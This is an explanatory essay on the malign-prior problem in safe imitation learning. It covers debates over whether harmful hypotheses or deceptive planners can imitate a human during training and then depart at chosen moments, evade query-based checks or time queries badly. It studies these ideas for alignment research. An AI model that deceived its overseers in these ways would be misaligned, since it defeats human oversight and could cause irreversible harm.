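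The total number of bits doesn't appear in this formula. If the true policy takes 30 bits and the only harmful hypothesis takes 20, r is 2^10, or 1,024. It is also 1,024 if the true policy takes a trillion bits and the harmful hypothesis takes ten fewer. The total still affects how much the imitator has to learn before only good predictors remain, but in Vanessa Kosoy's analysis for deterministic humans, that amount grows only linearly with the number of bits. The number of queries added by harmful hypotheses grows with r, which is exponential in the difference in bits.

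The table shows r for true policies of a trillion bits. Working time assumes r queries at one a minute.

| Advantage of the harmful hypotheses | As a share of a trillion bits | r | Working time for r queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 100 billion | 1,024 | 2 days |
| 20 bits | 1 in 50 billion | about 1 million | 8.7 years |
| 30 bits | 1 in 33 billion | about 1 billion | 8,900 years |
| 100 bits | 1 in 10 billion | about 10^30 | 10^25 years |

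In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano said it wouldn't be very surprising if the intended model took 100 bits more than a harmful one when both take a trillion. He would have found it more surprising if the two lengths were almost equal. A 100-bit difference would give the harmful model 2^100 times the prior weight of the intended one. That would also make the imitator impossible to run, because α would have to be below about 10^(-30) and the top set could then hold 10^30 policies.

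### Does a harmful hypothesis contain the truth?

Michael Cohen's best guess was that the true policy takes fewer bits to describe than a harmful one. To avoid elimination, a harmful hypothesis has to compute what the human would do and also specify when and how to depart from it. Cohen argued that removing the second part leaves a shorter program that simply imitates the human.

We can prove this for some harmful hypotheses. Suppose each one consists of the true policy's own program, a c-bit marker indicating a departure from that policy, and a description of the departure. If no description is the beginning of another, the Kraft inequality limits their combined weight to 2^(-c) times that of the true policy. With a ten-bit marker, r is below 1/1,000. So r can exceed one only if some harmful hypotheses reproduce the human's behavior with less code than the true policy's own program.

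Christiano replied that harmful hypotheses might be simpler than the true human policy, because a program can generate a component longer than itself. The first billion digits of π take 3.3 billion bits to write out, but a program of a few thousand bits can compute them. Similarly, a short program could generate a long simulation of a human and then run it. He thought the simplest model would almost certainly have this form even if nothing harmful were involved.

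An honest program could use the same trick. If a harmful program computes the human's exact policy internally, adding an instruction to output only that result turns it into an honest program. The honest program is longer only by that instruction, so a harmful program of this kind can't be shorter than the true policy by more than the instruction's length. But a 100-bit instruction would be enough to produce the ratio of 2^100, and nobody has shown that a shorter one would work.

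Christiano called this step the central issue. If it worked completely, the simplest model that fits the data would be safe and the imitator wouldn't need a top set. Cohen agreed, and said that the simplest model would most likely be safe and that the work on queries was for the case where it wasn't.

Cohen also suggested that if data from a true policy favor some harmful hypothesis over an honest one, then data generated by that harmful hypothesis should favor a second harmful hypothesis, and so on without end. Christiano saw no reason for this regress to continue. He argued that the first harmful hypothesis gains weight because it replaces a poor simplicity prior with a better one and so infers the human's behavior faster, an improvement that can be made only once.

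Koen Holtman doubted that any general answer exists. Many goals take fewer bits to write down than the goal of a human demonstrator, so a prior that favors short descriptions may well favor planners with the wrong goal. Holtman expected the true policy to be simpler than the harmful hypotheses in some encodings but not in others, and thought it worth finding out which kind neural networks use.

### Many hypotheses, one query

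A large r does not necessarily mean many queries. Cohen pointed out that if a single harmful hypothesis has n times the weight of the true policy, one query is enough to stop it, rather than n. One query also stops any number of hypotheses that depart from the human's behavior at the same moment.

Christiano answered that if one harmful hypothesis is 100 bits simpler than the true policy, then about 2^100 others are no more complex than that policy. Adding bits to the first hypothesis's program, whether useful or not, is enough to create them.

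The number of queries depends on whether the bits are useless or useful. Useless bits leave the behavior unchanged, so programs that differ only in those bits all depart from the human's policy at the same step, and a single answer removes them. Useful bits could make programs depart at different steps. A trillion is about 2^40, so 100 bits are more than enough to specify any step in a trillion, and the imitator might have to ask at every one. We can't tell from the ratio alone which case is closer to the truth.

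Cohen and Christiano never agreed on whether harmful hypotheses would spread out their departures. Cohen compared spreading them out to a public good, because it would use up the human's time and so help harmful hypotheses in general, but no individual hypothesis would gain by contributing. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, asked why the hypotheses couldn't coordinate.

### Where in the universe do the data come from?

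The best-known account of how a harmful hypothesis could be shorter than the true policy comes from Christiano's 2016 essay on the universal prior from Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which covers all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. A program can predict a person by simulating the whole universe, but it also needs a translation rule for where in the universe to read off the data. This rule may be long even though the laws of physics may be short, since picking out one atom among 10^80 takes about 266 bits.

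Christiano imagined a different universe, also with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. They guess that someone elsewhere may be using the universal prior to predict important events, so they broadcast simulated records of such events that become false at a crucial moment. A program that simulates these beings makes the right predictions until that moment. The beings would simulate only places where a prediction has large consequences. If one place in 2^100 is like that, a program that starts from the beings needs 100 fewer bits for its translation rule, but it needs extra bits to describe the beings and find their broadcast.

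Kosoy first argued that r could be large only if we were almost certainly living in such a simulation, in which case we would have bigger problems than AI. Kosoy later withdrew the argument, conceding that the harmful hypothesis can make the translation rule much shorter because it explains why the AI is at a point worth attacking.

Kosoy then proposed a prior meant to remove this advantage. It favors short descriptions of physics and translation rules that are easy to compute, even if the rules are long. Drawing a hypothesis from it takes four steps.

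1. Draw a program from the universal prior. This plays the part of physics.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often gives very large values, with probabilities proportional to n^(-1-a) for a small positive a.
3. Draw a machine with n internal states at random, with every table of transitions between states equally likely. The machine reads symbols one at a time and has no other memory.
4. Feed the program's output into the machine. What comes out is the prediction.

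If a is 0.01, about half of the machines have more than 10^30 states. Kosoy's idea was that every hypothesis now gets a large budget for its translation rule, so a harmful one gains nothing by having a short rule. The combined prior differs from an ordinary simplicity prior only by a constant factor, but Kosoy remarked that the original problem is also just a constant factor.

Christiano had considered a similar idea but ran into a problem with giant universes that carry out every possible computation. Such a universe has a short description, and the translation rule could then select any computation, apparently without penalty. Kosoy replied that the selection does carry a penalty. If the selection requires a particular k-state machine inside a random n-state machine, the chance of finding that machine there is roughly n^(-k), far less than the 2^(-k) for a k-bit program. For k = 1,000 and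 n = 1,000,000, these chances are about 10^(-6,000) and 10^(-301).

But the same calculation applies to an honest translation rule. If that rule needs k particular states, it also has a probability of about n^(-k). If it is part of the program instead, its length counts against it as before. The sketch makes all tables of a given size equally probable, but long rules are still improbable. Kosoy expected a theorem that two agents in the same universe with similar information would reach similar conclusions under this prior, but did not prove one in the discussion.

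Christiano objected more broadly that translation rules are only one of several known faults in the universal prior, and that an attacker needs only one fault that the designers have missed. Christiano preferred to aim for a predictor that would detect any improvement on its prior that beings inside one of its hypotheses could detect. Kosoy thought most faults would be harmless. Kosoy argued that a fault that favors certain universes also favors attackers who evolved in them, but that those attackers would tend to share the fault and aim at the wrong targets. The fault would therefore change the weights of the harmful hypotheses and the true one by similar factors.

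### Cohen and Hutter's case for the simpler truth

Cohen and Hutter returned to the question in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, November 2025). They make their basic argument without mentioning priors. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be imitating humans extremely poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a catastrophe. The argument doesn't exclude a hypothesis that imitates well throughout training and departs from human behavior later, so Cohen and Hutter also have to argue that such hypotheses are unlikely.

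Against Christiano's essay, Cohen and Hutter compare three explanations of a record of human actions.

- The first describes how the Earth works and where on it the data come from.
- The second describes what makes a world important and exploitable, then which such world the Earth is, then where on it the data come from.
- The third is like the second, except that it describes intelligent beings who choose to broadcast samples from important and exploitable worlds.

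Cohen and Hutter argue that the second explanation is simpler than the third because it can sample directly from whatever distribution of worlds the beings sample from. The beings also have to find the right location within the chosen world, so they don't avoid that step. Besides being intelligent, they must be willing to spend resources on a scheme whose success they could never verify. Cohen and Hutter add that if the third explanation were the simplest, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

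Cole Wyeth once relied on much the same reasoning as that last remark, but gave it up in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). We know that whoever makes predictions about our universe is inside it. The universal prior doesn't include this knowledge, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a robot's sensors and not, say, from the inside of a star. If the hypothesis describes a universe full of beings who care about decision-makers, their interest can supply some of those bits, so the prior may give these beings more weight than we should.

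Wyeth also lists many obstacles. The beings' universe has to be simple and produce life fairly early, because specifying a very late time also takes bits. It needs enough computing power for the simulations, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes. A hypothesis that contains a definition of intelligence would be shorter if it pointed directly to the predictor and left out the beings.

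That is close to Cohen and Hutter's second explanation. The beings make the description shorter only if a universe that gives rise to them takes fewer bits to describe than the idea of an important place does. Cohen and Hutter are confident that it takes more. Wyeth isn't sure, but thinks that describing the place directly can't take many more bits than describing the beings' universe, because intelligence is easy to describe once the physics of that universe is given. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". A difference of 100 bits in either direction would settle the question, but neither side has an estimate nearly that precise.

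Some of Wyeth's readers debated whether bounds on prediction error make a Solomonoff-style predictor trustworthy. One argued that they do, even with limits on program length and running time. Another replied that a harmful hypothesis also predicts very well on average and can make its few errors at chosen moments. This reader offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the bounds would rule out such a hypothesis.

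The arithmetic supports the second reader's view. If the true policy takes a trillion bits, Solomonoff's bound allows a total error of about 690 billion. When a harmful hypothesis with a 100-bit advantage finally departs from a deterministic human, the mixture's error at that step is only about 69. The bound therefore allows ten billion errors of this size, even though a single one could be fatal.

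The forum index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 on variations of Christiano's argument. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to prove that simplicity priors favor harmful hypotheses over the true policy, or the reverse.

### No known lower bound

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, in a May 2021 forum post titled *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, called it "exactly wrong" to assume that harmful hypotheses must be more complex because they contain a model of the world plus something extra. He wrote that nobody knows how to prove such a lower bound on their complexity, and that if somebody did, we could avoid the problem by choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits.

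Demski gives several reasons to doubt that a harmful hypothesis must be much longer than an honest one. A model of people already has to describe goals and planning, so a harmful hypothesis may be able to reuse that description. If the data reflect the whole world, the model may already cover how people train and use AI systems. And a short piece of added code might turn any honest hypothesis into a harmful one, in which case their lengths would always be close. This last point doesn't make r large, since the added code takes extra bits, but it means designers can't count on harmful hypotheses being much longer.

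Penalizing running time doesn't clearly help. Carlsmith discusses the argument that AI systems that fake good behavior during training have to do extra reasoning. The universal prior ignores the time this takes, but some priors penalize it. The speed prior, for example, halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. Demski objects that a person needs only a fixed amount of computation for each new action, so a penalty mild enough to allow a model of a human will also allow a planner of similar ability. A harmful program could also spread a long calculation over many steps.

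Demski also criticizes the method of acting only when a set of hypotheses agrees. Copying even 100 neurons with ten possible configurations each would mean considering 10^100 hypotheses, so the true one is unlikely to be in any set that a computer can run. The objection Demski considers decisive is that harmful hypotheses can still control when the system asks for help, even if the set contains an honest one. They might force a query when the human is likely to answer badly, or when asking itself does damage. Kosoy's fourth safety assumption rules out this possibility.

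Designers also can't wait for every harmful hypothesis to differ from the human before they use the system. A short program can copy the human until some other calculation finishes, and then behave differently. The busy beaver function gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. One simple machine with only two symbols and five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. The human may therefore have to stay available indefinitely.

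### Training that keeps only one model

So far the imitator has been an ideal Bayesian reasoner that assigns a weight to every hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers now regularly use Solomonoff's theory to help explain deep learning, so arguments about simplicity may apply to neural networks too. But Hubinger objected in the 2021 discussion that practical training searches step by step for one model that works. This resembles picking the most probable hypothesis and leaves no set of alternatives whose predictions could differ.

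Cohen's point about a single query doesn't help a learner that keeps only the most probable hypothesis. Such a learner can follow a harmful hypothesis that is just one bit shorter than the true policy, and with no alternatives to compare it against, nothing triggers a query when that hypothesis departs from the true policy. A learner that instead keeps a top set including the true policy can stop a harmful hypothesis with 2^100 times the true policy's weight.

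Hubinger illustrated the risk with two models that both plan ahead. One pursues the intended goal. The other pursues a different goal but behaves well during training because it expects to gain from this later. If their planning parts are equally long, the models differ in length only because their goals do. The intended goal may be complicated, whereas almost any simple goal will do for the second model, so the second model may be shorter.

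The comparison is less clear for imitation. An honest imitator must contain a description of the human's behavior but not a planner with the intended goal, and the harmful model must contain that description too. Cohen and Hutter similarly object that the examples in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on such deceptive models involve systems that learn from reward, so they don't show that an imitator would become deceptive.

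Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would tend to remove a deceptive planner from an imitating network. Some part of the network has to predict what the human would do. During training, the planner's only useful function is to approve that prediction, which a constant "yes" could do just as well. Training adjusts the network's parameters to improve imitation, so it would gradually repurpose the planner's parameters. They say that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's design and is weaker if the planner shares parameters with the part that imitates. The argument also doesn't apply to the Bayesian imitator, which only changes the weights of its hypotheses.

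Kosoy suggested recovering a set of alternatives by training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger and Demski both doubted that such networks would fail independently. Even if they did, and each run had a 10% chance of producing a safe model, ten runs would produce at least one safe model only 65% of the time. Reaching 99% would take 44 runs, and all 44 models would then have to agree before the system could act.
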